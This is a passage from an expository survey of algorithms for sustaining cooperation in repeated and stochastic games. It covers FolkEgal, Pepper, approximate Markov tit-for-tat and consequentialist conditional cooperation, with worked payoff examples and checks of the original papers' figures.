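The folk theorem establishes that equilibria exist, but computer scientists also wanted to compute them. In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2005) gave an algorithm for two-player games that are repeated indefinitely and in which players care about their average payoff. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can find an equilibrium that quickly for every game played only once.

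Repetition makes the task easier because the algorithm can follow the proof of the folk theorem. It first finds the harshest punishment each player can impose on the other, and what the punished player would still earn. This means solving two zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and linear programming does that quickly. The algorithm then looks for a mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than they would earn under punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is to defect, which leaves the punished player with 1, and mutual cooperation gives both players more. The resulting strategies need only a finite memory.

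The method does not extend to three or more players, as Andersen and Conitzer explain. When two players randomise independently, finding the most severe punishment they can impose on a third is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general algorithm is known. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) still cites this as the obstacle to extending Littman and Stone's technique. Halpern, Pass and Seeman's *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) avoids this obstacle by assuming that the players have limited computing power and that secure public-key encryption exists, which allows its algorithm to find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

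Andersen and Conitzer also question whether players need the most severe punishment, since any punishment that makes a player regret cheating is enough. Their algorithm has each punisher randomise over a few actions picked at random, then looks for an outcome that all the players prefer to being punished. In tests on two-player games, it was faster than linear programming in eight families and slower in ten. It does badly when the players' interests are nearly opposed, because few outcomes then satisfy both. The deep agents of 2017 rely on the same relaxation, since they punish by following a learned selfish policy, which need not be the harshest punishment possible.

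### Extending the algorithms to games with states

Littman and Stone's algorithm needs a table of every strategy. For a Markov game of unlimited length, that table would be infinite, and even the strategies that ignore the past are too many to list. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) avoids the table with an algorithm called FolkEgal. The players repeat a whole Markov game indefinitely, starting over each time. FolkEgal targets the egalitarian point, the outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their minimax values.

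FolkEgal begins by solving two zero-sum Markov games, which give the minimax values and the policies for punishing. It then treats the two players as one decision-maker who maximises a weighted sum of their rewards, $wR_1 + (1-w)R_2$. Putting all the weight on one player gives the best outcome for that player. Starting from the two outcomes found this way, FolkEgal repeatedly picks the weight at which its current pair of outcomes score equally and solves the joint problem again. The new outcome replaces one of the pair, and the remaining search region shrinks by at least half. If no single policy gives both players the same gain, they alternate between two policies from one game to the next. If one player departs from the plan, the other punishes it in later games.

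Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five small grid games. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can race for a goal in the centre or each walk to a private goal at the side. A goal is worth 100 points, each step loses a player 1 point, and the game ends when anyone reaches a goal. Racing for the centre is the defection because it earns a player more points whatever the other does, but if both race, only one scores. Players who defend against the worst case both race and average 46.5 points, while FolkEgal's players average 88.8.

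FolkEgal found a slightly better plan than the researchers had expected, which was for both players to walk to their private goals. In FolkEgal's plan, one player walks to the nearer central goal, waits beside it until the other is about to score, and then steps in at the same time. The players alternate roles from game to game. The plan needs close coordination, and a partner who had learned the more obvious form of cooperation would not know whose turn it was to wait.

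Another of the games shows how much the choice of objective can matter. One outcome gives the players about 32 and 42, and another gives them 85 and −10. FolkEgal mixes the two so that each player gets 37.2. A designer who compared the outcomes by total payoff would choose 85 and −10, which adds up to 75 rather than 74, even though the second player could get 0 by refusing to move.

Crandall (2012), in *Just Add Pepper*, approached the problem as one of learning. His algorithm, Pepper, starts without knowing how moves change the state, and it never learns the partner's payoffs, though it does see the partner's moves. It uses a separate learner in each state and gives that learner a payoff table, as if the state were a small repeated game. Each entry is the immediate reward for a pair of moves plus the expected reward from the rest of the game:

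$$\hat{R}_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s').$$

The value of later states, V, is hard to estimate because it depends on what both players will have learned to do there. Pepper starts with optimistic estimates, so that the agent doesn't give up on cooperation too early, and gradually replaces them with the rewards it has received. If the entries in a state's table are still falling, Pepper goes back to the optimistic estimates for that state.

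Crandall tested Pepper in a maze with four gates, where players are tempted to use the nearest one. Mutual cooperation earns each player 5 points and mutual defection earns each 2, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner gets 1. He combined Pepper with several existing learners for matrix games. The best was M-Qubed, which remembers recent moves and falls back on a defensive strategy once its losses pass a set limit. He entered the pair in a tournament of 12 algorithms. Each match had 200,000 games, and only the last 10,000 counted towards the score. M-Qubed with Pepper came first with an average of 3.70, ahead of constant defection (3.51) and tit-for-tat (3.47).

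| Partner | Average payoff to M-Qubed with Pepper |
|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 5.00 |
| Always defects | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.86 |
| Always cooperates | 7.00 |

It learned to cooperate with a copy of itself and to protect itself against defectors, but it also exploited a partner that always cooperated. A conditional cooperator would have earned only 5 with that partner. Crandall counts the exploitation as a success because he wants agents to earn as much as possible against each partner. None of the learning algorithms cooperated reliably with tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat program responded to its partner's overall conduct in a game, but each of Pepper's learners considered only what followed within its own state, so it could not connect a defection with retaliation in the next game.

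None of these algorithms suits an agent that meets a stranger in a game like Coins. FolkEgal needs the full rules and both players' payoffs, and must calculate a value for every state. If each free square in Coins can hold a red coin, a blue coin or nothing, the 5-by-5 board has more than 50 trillion states. Pepper can learn the rules, but it needs many visits to each state and many thousands of games against the same partner. As Lerer and Peysakhovich point out, the earlier algorithms also punish a defection in one game by changing strategy in the next. An agent that will play its partner only once has to notice the defection and respond during that game.

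## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, 2017: switching between two learned policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), that can detect cheating and respond to it within a single game. Before the game it learns one policy for cooperating and another for defecting. During the game it keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by cheating. When the estimate gets too high, the agent defects for a while and then goes back to cooperating.

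### Keeping account of the partner's gains

The two kinds of self-play described earlier produce a pair of cooperative policies, $\pi_1^C$ and $\pi_2^C$, and a pair of defecting policies, $\pi_1^D$ and $\pi_2^D$. The agent needs both policies in each pair because it has to work out what a cooperative partner would have done and how a selfish partner would fare under punishment.

The agent learns only the two policies. The rule for switching between them is written by hand, whereas Eccles and colleagues later had agents learn reciprocal behaviour itself while playing alongside selfish learners. The simpler approach has the advantage of needing no new training method. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that their construction can handle social dilemmas in any environment, such as an Atari game, where self-play can produce good players of a zero-sum game.

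Suppose the agent is player 1. At every step it compares its partner's action with the one the cooperative policy prescribes in the partner's position. The debit for that step is the difference in value to the partner:

$$d_t = Q_2^{CC}(s_t, a_{2,t}) - Q_2^{CC}(s_t, \pi_2^C(s_t)).$$

Here $Q_2^{CC}$ is the partner's expected payoff if it takes an action now and both players cooperate from the next step onwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who defects gets 5 instead of 3 and the future payoffs are the same in both terms, so the debit is 2. The debit for cooperating is zero.

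The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts by cooperating, with a balance of zero.
2. While it cooperates, it adds each debit to the balance.
3. If the balance passes a tolerance threshold, it resets the balance to zero and plays its defecting policy for k steps.
4. After the k steps it cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In Coins, the debit lets the agent judge its partner's behaviour one step at a time. Suppose the partner, playing blue, has a blue coin one step to its right and a red coin two steps to its left. Also suppose that no other coins appear, the agent is too far away to interfere, and γ is 0.9. A cooperative partner would step right and collect 1 point immediately, but this one goes left for the red coin first and then comes back for the blue one.

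| Step | Partner's move | Value of that move | Value of the prescribed move | Debit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, towards the red coin | 0.81 | 1.00 | −0.19 |
| 2 | Left, taking the red coin | 1.73 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 3 to 5 | Right, taking the blue coin on the last step | same as prescribed | | 0 |

The first debit is negative because $Q_2^{CC}$ assumes that the partner will cooperate from the next step, so walking towards the red coin only wastes time. The agent detects the theft only when the partner takes the coin, but it doesn't have to guess where the partner is heading.

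Discounted back to the first step, the debits add up to −0.19 + 0.9 × 0.83, or about 0.56. This equals the partner's gain from the detour, which was worth 0.90 + 0.66 = 1.56 instead of 1. Each debit is the expected reward from the step, plus the discounted value of cooperating from the new state, minus the value of cooperating from the old one. Adding the discounted debits cancels the values of the intermediate states and leaves the difference between what the partner earned and what it would have earned by cooperating throughout. This result is the performance difference lemma from reinforcement learning. It holds on average if the agent discounts the debits and counts the negative ones, and it explains why a sum of single-step comparisons can measure cheating that takes many steps.

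Honest partners also don't build up a debit by moving differently from the prescribed policy. If the partner's coin is two squares up and two to the right, six shortest routes lead to it. The cooperative policy may prescribe one, but a partner who takes another arrives just as soon, so its debit is zero. A partner who dawdles loses points of its own and doesn't build up a positive balance either.

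However, the debit counts only the partner's gain, not the agent's loss. A partner that collects its own coins better than the learned policy does would build up a positive balance without taking anything from the agent, and a partner that lowered both players' payoffs would build up none. The first problem would disappear if the cooperative policy were perfect, because any action that raised the partner's payoff would then lower the agent's by at least as much.

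### Estimating the debit with rollouts

The agent can't calculate $Q_2^{CC}$ exactly in a game as large as Coins, so Lerer and Peysakhovich have it estimate the debit with pairs of rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game from the current state. In the first rollout, the partner takes the action it really took, and in the second, the prescribed action. Both players then follow their cooperative policies for a fixed number of steps. The agent subtracts the partner's total reward in the second rollout from that in the first, and averages this difference over many pairs.

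The rollouts must be long enough for the consequences of the action to appear. In Coins, an agent gets a reward as soon as it takes the other player's coin, but in a game like Pong, a shot brings no reward until the ball gets past the other player.

Rollouts take a lot of computation. With 100 pairs of 20-step rollouts, the agent would simulate 4,000 steps for every step of the real game. It also needs an accurate simulator, a full view of the current state and a record of its partner's actions.

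A neural network trained to predict $Q_2^{CC}$ would take much less computation to run, but Lerer and Peysakhovich found it harder to use, partly because a debit is a small difference between two large numbers. If the values are around 20 points, a 5% error is 1 point, as much as a stolen coin is worth to the thief. The network is also trained on games in which both players cooperate, so its training data contain few examples of cheating, and those are the actions whose values matter most.

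Errors from rollouts and networks also accumulate differently. Suppose the rollouts give each debit a random error of 0.2 points. Over 500 steps with an honest partner, the errors partly cancel, and the balance typically ends up about 4.5 points from zero. A network may make the same error in many similar states. If it overestimates each debit by only 0.02 points, an honest partner accumulates 10 points over those 500 steps. More rollouts reduce the random error, but rerunning the network doesn't reduce its error because it gives the same estimate each time.

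Either way, the agent needs a threshold above zero, because otherwise it would punish a cooperating partner the first time an estimate came out slightly too high.

### How long to punish

The punishment should cost the partner more than it gained. Let $D_kC$ stand for playing the defecting policy for k steps and the cooperative policy from then on. If both players do this from state s, the partner loses

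$$L_k(s) = V_2(s, \pi_1^C, \pi_2^C) - V_2(s, \pi_1^{D_kC}, \pi_2^{D_kC})$$

compared with unbroken cooperation. The agent chooses the shortest punishment for which this loss is greater than α times the partner's gain, where α is a safety factor set by the designer (not the learning rate of the same name). It can estimate the loss with rollouts too.

The condition printed in the paper has the two values reversed. As written, it would require a punishment to leave the partner better off than cooperation, so no ordinary punishment would qualify. The proof in the appendix has the values in the correct order.

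In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, the partner loses 2 points for each step of mutual defection, since it earns 1 instead of 3. Its discounted loss is 2 over one step and 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 over two. If the partner defected once, it gained 2. With α = 1.5, its loss from the punishment must exceed 1.5 × 2 = 3, so k = 2.

One step of punishment would not be enough, because it takes away only as much as the partner gained and comes a round later. Discounted to the time of the defection, the partner's loss is 1.8. Two steps take away 3.42 on the same basis. Setting α to at least 1/γ, about 1.11 here, always makes up for this delay.

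Two steps of punishment deter cheating when γ + γ² is greater than 1, that is, when γ is above about 0.62. Longer punishments work for less patient partners, but no length works when γ is below 0.5, which is also the limit for grim trigger.

In this game, amTFT behaves somewhat differently from tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat agent keeps defecting until its partner cooperates, and the partner earns 0 in the round when it does. An amTFT agent punishes for a set time, then resumes cooperating without requiring its partner to cooperate first. Its punishments resemble the price wars in Green and Porter's cartel model.

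If the tolerance threshold is 3, a partner can defect once without any response, which leaves a balance of 2. A second defection raises the balance to 4 and triggers punishment. The paper's pseudocode is inconsistent about how much punishment follows, because it multiplies α by the balance in one place and by the threshold in another. With α = 1.5, the first version requires a loss of more than 6, which takes four steps, and the second requires a loss of more than 4.5, which takes three. Using the balance is safer, because otherwise a partner could make one very large gain and be punished only for a small one.

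If the balance shrinks only when the agent punishes, a partner can take at most roughly the threshold without being punished, however long the game lasts. But accidental defections also add to the balance. A partner who defects by accident once in 100 rounds would reach a balance of 4 after about 200 rounds, and the agent would punish it. Gradually writing off old debits would avoid this, but it would also let a partner exploit the agent indefinitely by taking a little at a time.

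### The theorem

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that cooperating is a best response to an amTFT agent under certain conditions. The agent must have exact policies and values and no tolerance, so that it punishes every profitable departure from cooperation. The game must also meet three requirements.

The first is exchangeability, which means that any two cooperative policies still produce cooperation when paired. Two drivers on a narrow road can cooperate by both keeping left or both keeping right, but they will collide if each has learned a different convention. In such a game, the agent could not use its own cooperative policy to predict how a cooperative partner behaves.

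The defecting policy must also be dominant during punishment. If the agent is going to defect for k more steps and then cooperate, the partner can do no better over those k steps than to follow its own defecting policy. For any alternative policy A,

$$V_2(s, \pi_1^{D_kC}, \pi_2^{D_kC}) \geq V_2(s, \pi_1^{D_kC}, \pi_2^{A_kC}).$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is always true, since defecting earns more in each round and the partner can't shorten the punishment. In a larger game, the partner might do better by using the last few steps of the punishment to prepare for when cooperation resumes. It would then lose less than the agent had calculated.

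Finally, in every state, the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection must be large enough for some punishment to outweigh the gain from cheating. This condition fails if a partner can gain a lot by cheating when it has little left to lose from punishment.

The theorem shows that the partner does best by following its cooperative policy while the agent cooperates and its defecting policy while the agent punishes. If the agent starts by cooperating and neither makes a mistake, the two cooperate throughout. If a punishment is under way, they return to cooperation when it ends.

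The proof relies on the one-shot deviation principle. Once the agent's rule is fixed, the partner faces an ordinary single-player decision problem whose state includes the number of punishment steps remaining. With discounting and bounded rewards, a plan is optimal if the partner can't gain by departing from it once and then returning to it. This condition needs to be checked in only two kinds of situation.

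The partner's actions during a punishment don't affect when it ends. The partner therefore can't gain by departing from the defecting policy, because that policy is dominant.

While the agent is cooperating, suppose the partner takes some other action a that leads to a new state s′. If this gains it something, k steps of mutual defection follow, and then cooperation. Its total expected payoff is

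$$Q_2^{CC}(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[L_k(s')].$$

If the partner had followed the cooperative policy, it would have earned $Q_2^{CC}(s, \pi_2^C(s))$. Its net gain from departing is therefore the debit minus the discounted loss from the punishment. The agent chose k so that this loss exceeds the debit, which leaves the partner worse off for departing. With exchangeability, the same holds if the partner learned a different cooperative policy from the one the agent learned.

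This makes amTFT worth committing to, if the partner knows or can discover the rule. (Whether a partner that is still learning will discover it is a separate question.) It doesn't make a second amTFT agent the ideal partner. Suppose two of them, A and B, play the Prisoner's Dilemma with k = 2 and no tolerance, and neither counts debits while it is punishing. A defects once by accident:

| Round | A | B | What happens |
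|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | A slips |
| 2 | C | D | B begins its punishment |
| 3 | D | D | A begins to punish B for round 2 |
| 4 | D | C | B has finished, but A has not |
| 5 | C | D | B punishes A for round 4 |

Rounds 3 and 4 then repeat, followed by round 5, and so on indefinitely. Each player averages 2 points a round, less than the 2.5 that two tit-for-tat players earn by taking turns to retaliate. The partner in the theorem avoids this feud because it treats the agent's punishment as the expected consequence of its own defection, whereas a copy of amTFT treats the punishment as a new offence. A threshold above 2 would prevent a single slip from starting the feud, so tolerance matters even when the agents can calculate debits perfectly.

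### Three scores

Lerer and Peysakhovich compare strategies on three scores. Write $S_1(X,Y)$ for the first player's average payoff when strategy X meets strategy Y, and $S_2(X,Y)$ for the second player's. C and D are the policies that always cooperate and always defect. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SelfMatch}(X) &= S_1(X,X),\\
\text{Safety}(X) &= S_1(X,D) - S_1(D,D),\\
\text{IncentC}(X) &= S_2(X,C) - S_2(X,D).
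\end{aligned}$$

SelfMatch is what a strategy earns against a copy of itself. Safety measures how much the strategy loses by not defecting against a defector, and is usually zero or negative. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the strategy than by defecting against it. *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2018), a review by the same researchers, returns to the question and also proposes a way to measure a strategy's success.

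In a long Prisoner's Dilemma without errors, the scores per round would be:

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| amTFT, k = 2, no tolerance | 3 | −0.33 | 0.67 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger lose only one round to a constant defector, which makes no difference to a long-run average. An amTFT agent gives the defector another chance after every punishment and loses each time. Increasing α lengthens the punishments and improves both Safety and IncentC, but it also makes false alarms more harmful.

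These scores cover only three kinds of partner, so they don't measure performance against a partner who cheats just enough to stay within the agent's tolerance.

### Results in Coins

Lerer and Peysakhovich repeated the Coins training 100 times and then played 1,000 matches for each pairing of strategies. Their baseline, Grim, directly adapts grim trigger. It follows the cooperative policy until the partner takes an action that this policy would not have taken, and always defects after that.

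| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

These are points per player over a whole game. They are not comparable to the 25 points that each cooperator can earn in Eccles and colleagues' version, presumably because coins appear at a different rate there.

Grim did as well as tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, but it hardly cooperates in Coins. It compares actions rather than their values, so it counts a different route to the same coin as defection. If two cooperating players choose different moves in only one step out of 20, Grim starts defecting after about 20 steps on average, in a game that lasts about 500. It never returns to cooperation, so when it plays a copy of itself, both defect for nearly the whole game, which accounts for its SelfMatch of 2.

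The same early switch explains Grim's other scores. Its Safety is 0 because it behaves almost exactly like a defector. Its IncentC is very low because a partner who keeps cooperating loses coins to it for most of the game, while a partner who defects takes some back. A selfish partner would therefore do better by defecting against Grim, which is the opposite of what a trigger strategy should achieve.

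Against amTFT, a partner earns 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting. amTFT agents also cooperate well with copies of themselves, so feuds like the one between A and B must have been rare or short in this game.

amTFT only partly protects against defectors. Grim is close to a constant defector, so its IncentC of −59 is also a rough estimate of what an unconditional cooperator loses to a defector. By that estimate, amTFT avoids about three-quarters of the loss. But if a cooperative partner earns about 63 points with amTFT, as a copy does, a constant defector still earns about 30. That is less than it would earn by cooperating, but much more than the nearly zero it would earn against another defector.

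### The Pong Player's Dilemma

The second game is a version of the Atari game Pong. In ordinary Pong, a player who gets the ball past the other gains a point and the other loses one. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, the scorer still gains 1 but the other player loses 2. Each point therefore lowers the joint total by 1, so the best joint result is for nobody to score. Players cooperate by returning the ball where the other can reach it, while a selfish player tries to hit it past its partner.

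As in Coins, both policies use the same basic actions, moving the paddle up or down. Two cooperative players can also position their paddles differently and still return the ball, so Grim has the same problem.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 18 sets of policies for this game and again played 1,000 matches for each pairing. Their summary table gives amTFT a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5, which would mean that the agent loses little to a defector and gives its partner a modest reason to cooperate. The payoffs in their appendix give different results:

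| | Summary table | Calculated from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of amTFT | −1 | −11 − (−7) = −4 |
| IncentC of amTFT | 2.5 | −4 − (−4) = 0 |
| IncentC of Grim | −18 | −15 |

Rounding can't explain these differences, since rounding two payoffs to whole numbers changes the gap between them by at most 1. The scores for Coins match the appendix, so the problem is confined to Pong. Both sets of figures show Grim giving its partner a strong incentive to defect, but only one set shows amTFT giving its partner any incentive to cooperate.

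The individual payoffs in the appendix at least fit the rules of the game. When amTFT plays a defector, amTFT gets −11 and the defector −4. Each point lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1, so they must have played about 15 points, of which the defector must have won about nine. Two defectors get −7 each, so they play about 14 points. amTFT's punishments therefore did little to reduce the defector's payoff.

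A cooperative partner also gets −4 against amTFT, although it would get 0 if nobody scored. Either the learned cooperative policies sometimes miss the ball, or the agent sometimes punishes a partner who has done nothing wrong. The averages don't show which. If the appendix is right, a selfish partner would have no reason to prefer cooperation in this game, and the experimental support for amTFT comes only from Coins.

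## Consequentialist conditional cooperation, 2017: judging a partner by outcomes

An amTFT agent has to observe its partner's actions and predict their effects, which is often impossible. Two crews fishing from opposite shores of a lake, for example, can't watch each other. Even a player who sees every action may be unable to predict the effects if they depend on chance or appear much later. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore built an agent that ignores its partner's actions and tracks only its own rewards. It cooperates while it earns about as much as it would with a cooperative partner, and defects when it earns noticeably less. They call this rule consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC).

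### The rule

A CCC agent learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy in the same way as amTFT. It also needs two benchmarks, both long-run averages of its own reward per step: $\rho_{CC}$ is what it earns when both players cooperate, and $\rho_{CD}$ is what it earns when it cooperates and its partner defects. The threshold lies between them:

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

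At every step the agent computes its average reward since the game began. If the average is above T, it plays its cooperative policy, and otherwise it plays its defecting policy. The parameter α, which is unrelated to the safety factor in amTFT, sets the agent's leniency. When α is near 0, T is just below the cooperative rate, so a little bad luck is enough to make the agent defect. An agent with α near 1 tolerates almost complete exploitation.

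In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, $\rho_{CC}$ is 3 and $\rho_{CD}$ is 0, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7. Against a constant defector, the agent earns 0 in the first round and defects from then on. Mutual defection earns it only 1 a round, so its average never reaches 2.7.

This works only if T is higher than the payoff from mutual defection. At α = 0.9, T is 0.3, which is lower. Against a constant defector, the agent's average therefore rises above T whenever it defects for a while, and it cooperates again. It cooperates in 70% of rounds, and the defector averages 3.8 points, more than it could earn by cooperating.

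A partner who wants to restore cooperation has to raise the agent's average reward, which it can do by cooperating while the agent is still defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize." Tit-for-tat requires one such round, but a CCC agent requires more the longer the partner has defected. With T = 2.7, a partner who has defected for 10 rounds must cooperate for 8 rounds, earning nothing, before the agent cooperates. After 100 rounds of defection, the partner must cooperate for 75. In a richer game, the partner could speed this up by giving the agent extra reward in some other way.

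The long average also makes the agent slow to react late in a game. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner can defect 12 times before the agent responds.

After an accidental defection, two CCC agents may get stuck defecting because neither makes the first move to restore cooperation. Suppose both use T = 2.7, and agent A defects by accident in the second round. B's average falls to 1.5, so B defects in the third round while A cooperates. Both averages are now 2.67, which is below T, so both agents defect, earn 1 point each, and keep defecting forever. If the accident happens in any round from the third to the tenth, B retaliates once and then both agents cooperate again, because they have built up enough reward beforehand. If it happens in the eleventh round or later, B doesn't retaliate.

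### The theorem and its assumptions

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about the long run:

- **Cooperation wins.** If the partner always plays its cooperative policy, both players' average rewards approach what they would earn by cooperating throughout.
- **Defecting doesn't pay.** If the partner's policy holds the agent's long-run average below T, the partner averages no more than it would earn from mutual defection.

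The theorem requires exchangeability, as amTFT does. The two defecting policies must form a Nash equilibrium and earn each player less than cooperation does. When its partner always cooperates, the agent must also not lose payoff by defecting some of the time.

The main new assumption is reward ergodicity, which means that each pair of policies has long-run average rewards that don't depend on where the game starts or on early luck. The assumption holds for a lake that always restocks. It would fail if overfishing in the first few minutes could kill off the fish permanently, because the agent's average reward would stay low even if its partner had behaved perfectly ever since.

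To prove that cooperation wins, suppose the partner always cooperates. The agent then earns at least $\rho_{CC}$ on average, whether or not it is punishing. This is more than T, so its total reward exceeds the total it needs by a growing margin. Bad luck can still cause false alarms at first, but eventually the margin is so large that further bad luck is very unlikely to erase it, and from then on both players cooperate. The reward lost to false alarms is finite, so it doesn't affect the average over an endless game.

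The other half has a shorter proof. If the agent's average settles below T, the agent only defects after some point. Its defecting policy forms an equilibrium with the partner's defecting policy, so the partner's best reply is also to defect, which earns it at most the mutual-defection rate.

The theorem doesn't cover a copy of the agent, since a copy doesn't always cooperate. It also doesn't show that full cooperation is the partner's best response, because a partner can take something for itself while keeping the agent's average just above T. Peysakhovich and Lerer give no guarantee against an adversary that is willing to lose reward to hurt the agent. They argue that, against a partner that learns a long-run best response, the agent gets at least the payoff of mutual defection.

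The paper proposes changes for two kinds of game that break the strategy's assumptions. In the first, cooperation takes many steps. If cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, an agent that keeps switching between the two stays in the middle and earns nothing. A second, higher threshold for returning to cooperation makes the agent stick with each policy for longer. In the second kind, an unknown but permanent condition, such as whether a lake is rich or poor, multiplies both players' rewards by the same factor. The agent can then compare its rewards with its partner's instead of using a fixed threshold, as long as it can see its partner's rewards.

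### A threshold for short games

In a game of 1,000 steps, an honest partner may leave the agent below its long-run average for several reasons. The partner may have learned a slightly different cooperative policy, the game may have started in a poor position, or the rewards may simply have been unlucky. Peysakhovich and Lerer allow for all three with rollouts of the whole game. The agent simulates k games between two cooperators and k games in which it cooperates with a defector. For each step t it then sets a threshold for its total reward so far:

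$$\hat{T}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{R}^{CC}_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R^{CD}_{t,j}.$$

Here $\bar{R}^{CC}_t$ is the q-th percentile of the agent's total in the cooperative games, and the sum gives its average total against a defector. With q = 10%, one cooperative game in ten is below that percentile at any given step, and α adds further slack. A lower q or a higher α means fewer false alarms and more missed defections.

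These rollouts take much less computation than amTFT's. Peysakhovich and Lerer run 32 games of each kind and advance each by one step for every step of the real game. The agent could also compute all the thresholds in advance and would then need only its own score during play.

### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer designed Fishery as a game in which amTFT could not work, because neither player can see what the other does. Each player lives on its own side of a lake, a 5-by-5 grid. Young fish appear at random on both sides and mature as they swim across. A player catches a fish by moving onto it, and gets 1 point for a young fish and 3 for a mature one. Players cooperate by letting young fish swim to the other side.

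Suppose one fish appears on each side per minute and the players catch every fish they want. Two cooperators then each earn 3 points a minute, and two defectors each earn 1. A lone defector earns 4 by catching its own young fish and the mature ones its partner let through, and the partner earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma with almost the same payoffs as Axelrod's. The exploited player sees only that mature fish have stopped arriving, which could also happen for a while by chance.

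The hidden half of the lake also made training harder. Once a young fish has left an agent's side, the agent sees the same thing as if it had eaten the fish, but the players' joint future reward is 3 points higher. Networks that estimate value from what the agent sees give both situations the same value, and methods that relied on these networks failed to learn cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer used a policy-gradient method without value estimates, and trained 50 pairs of agents under selfish and joint rewards.

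With q = 10% and α = 0.05, the agent's total stayed above the threshold in most games between cooperators and fell below it early in most games against a defector. In 22 test pairings, CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. Agents then played a tournament of 1,000-step games against partners they had never trained with. CCC agents did well with copies of themselves, lost little to defectors and gave their partners a reason to cooperate.

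### Pong, with and without luck

A CCC agent can also play games in which it sees everything, so Peysakhovich and Lerer compared it with amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma, using the same 18 pairs of trained policies as in the amTFT experiments. They then changed one rule to make Risky Pong. A player who scores still gains 1 point, but the other player now loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2 points.

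| Game | Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pong | Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| Pong | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Always cooperate | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky Pong | Always defect | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

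In ordinary Pong, the simpler agent is slightly better on all three scores. It cooperates perfectly with a copy of itself and loses a quarter as much to a defector as an unconditional cooperator does. Peysakhovich and Lerer report that CCC also matched the action-based strategies in Coins on an 8-by-8 board.

The new matches also help resolve the conflict between the Pong figures that Lerer and Peysakhovich gave for amTFT. In these matches, amTFT's Safety was −5.2, close to the −4 calculated from their appendix, and its IncentC was 2.6, close to the 2.5 in their summary table. So amTFT probably gives its partner a modest reason to cooperate in Pong, but it protects itself less well than the summary table suggested.

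Risky Pong reverses the comparison between CCC and amTFT. A partner now earns 5.7 points more by defecting against a CCC agent than by cooperating with it, because the agent notices the harm too late. Each point the defector scores costs the agent 2 on average, with a variance of 0.1 × 20² − 2² = 36 and therefore a standard deviation of 6. After n scores the average loss per score has a standard error of 6/√n. The mean loss is twice its standard error when

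$$2 = 2 \times \frac{6}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so } n = 36.$$

If a loss of 2/p points occurs with probability p, the same calculation gives n = 4(1 − p)/p. A defector playing an unconditional cooperator scores only about 12 times in one of these 1,000-step games, so the game ends long before the agent has 36 scores to judge by.

The agent can react somewhat sooner than this, because two cooperators hardly ever score, so a single loss of 20 points is suspicious. But the first such loss comes on average with the defector's tenth score, and in 28% of games it would not happen within the defector's first 12 scores. An agent that waited for it would cooperate for about 60% of the game. This is roughly consistent with CCC's loss of 12.2 points to defectors, about half the 23.6 that an unconditional cooperator lost.

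Part of the problem is that the agent tracks points. In Risky Pong it can also see the ball go past it, and if it counted missed balls instead, it would detect a defector about as quickly as in ordinary Pong. But researchers would have to design such a count for each game, whereas every reinforcement learning agent already receives a reward.

amTFT still discourages defection in Risky Pong, but it pays for this with its SelfMatch of −3.6. Two amTFT agents lose more than half of what they could have gained by cooperating. The likely cause is noise in the rollouts, where a few simulated losses of 20 points can make an honest move look like cheating. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the agent needs many more rollouts in this game.

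### Actions, their expected effects, and outcomes

The deep agents described so far judge a partner in three different ways:

| Basis of judgement | What the agent needs | When it punishes an honest partner | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether actions match (Grim) | A view of the partner's actions | The partner takes another route to the same end | Very little |
| What actions are worth (amTFT) | The same view, and a simulator or accurate values | The value estimates are wrong | Gains within its tolerance |
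| What has happened (CCC) | Its own rewards and a set of thresholds | The agent has bad luck | Harm that is late or hidden by luck |

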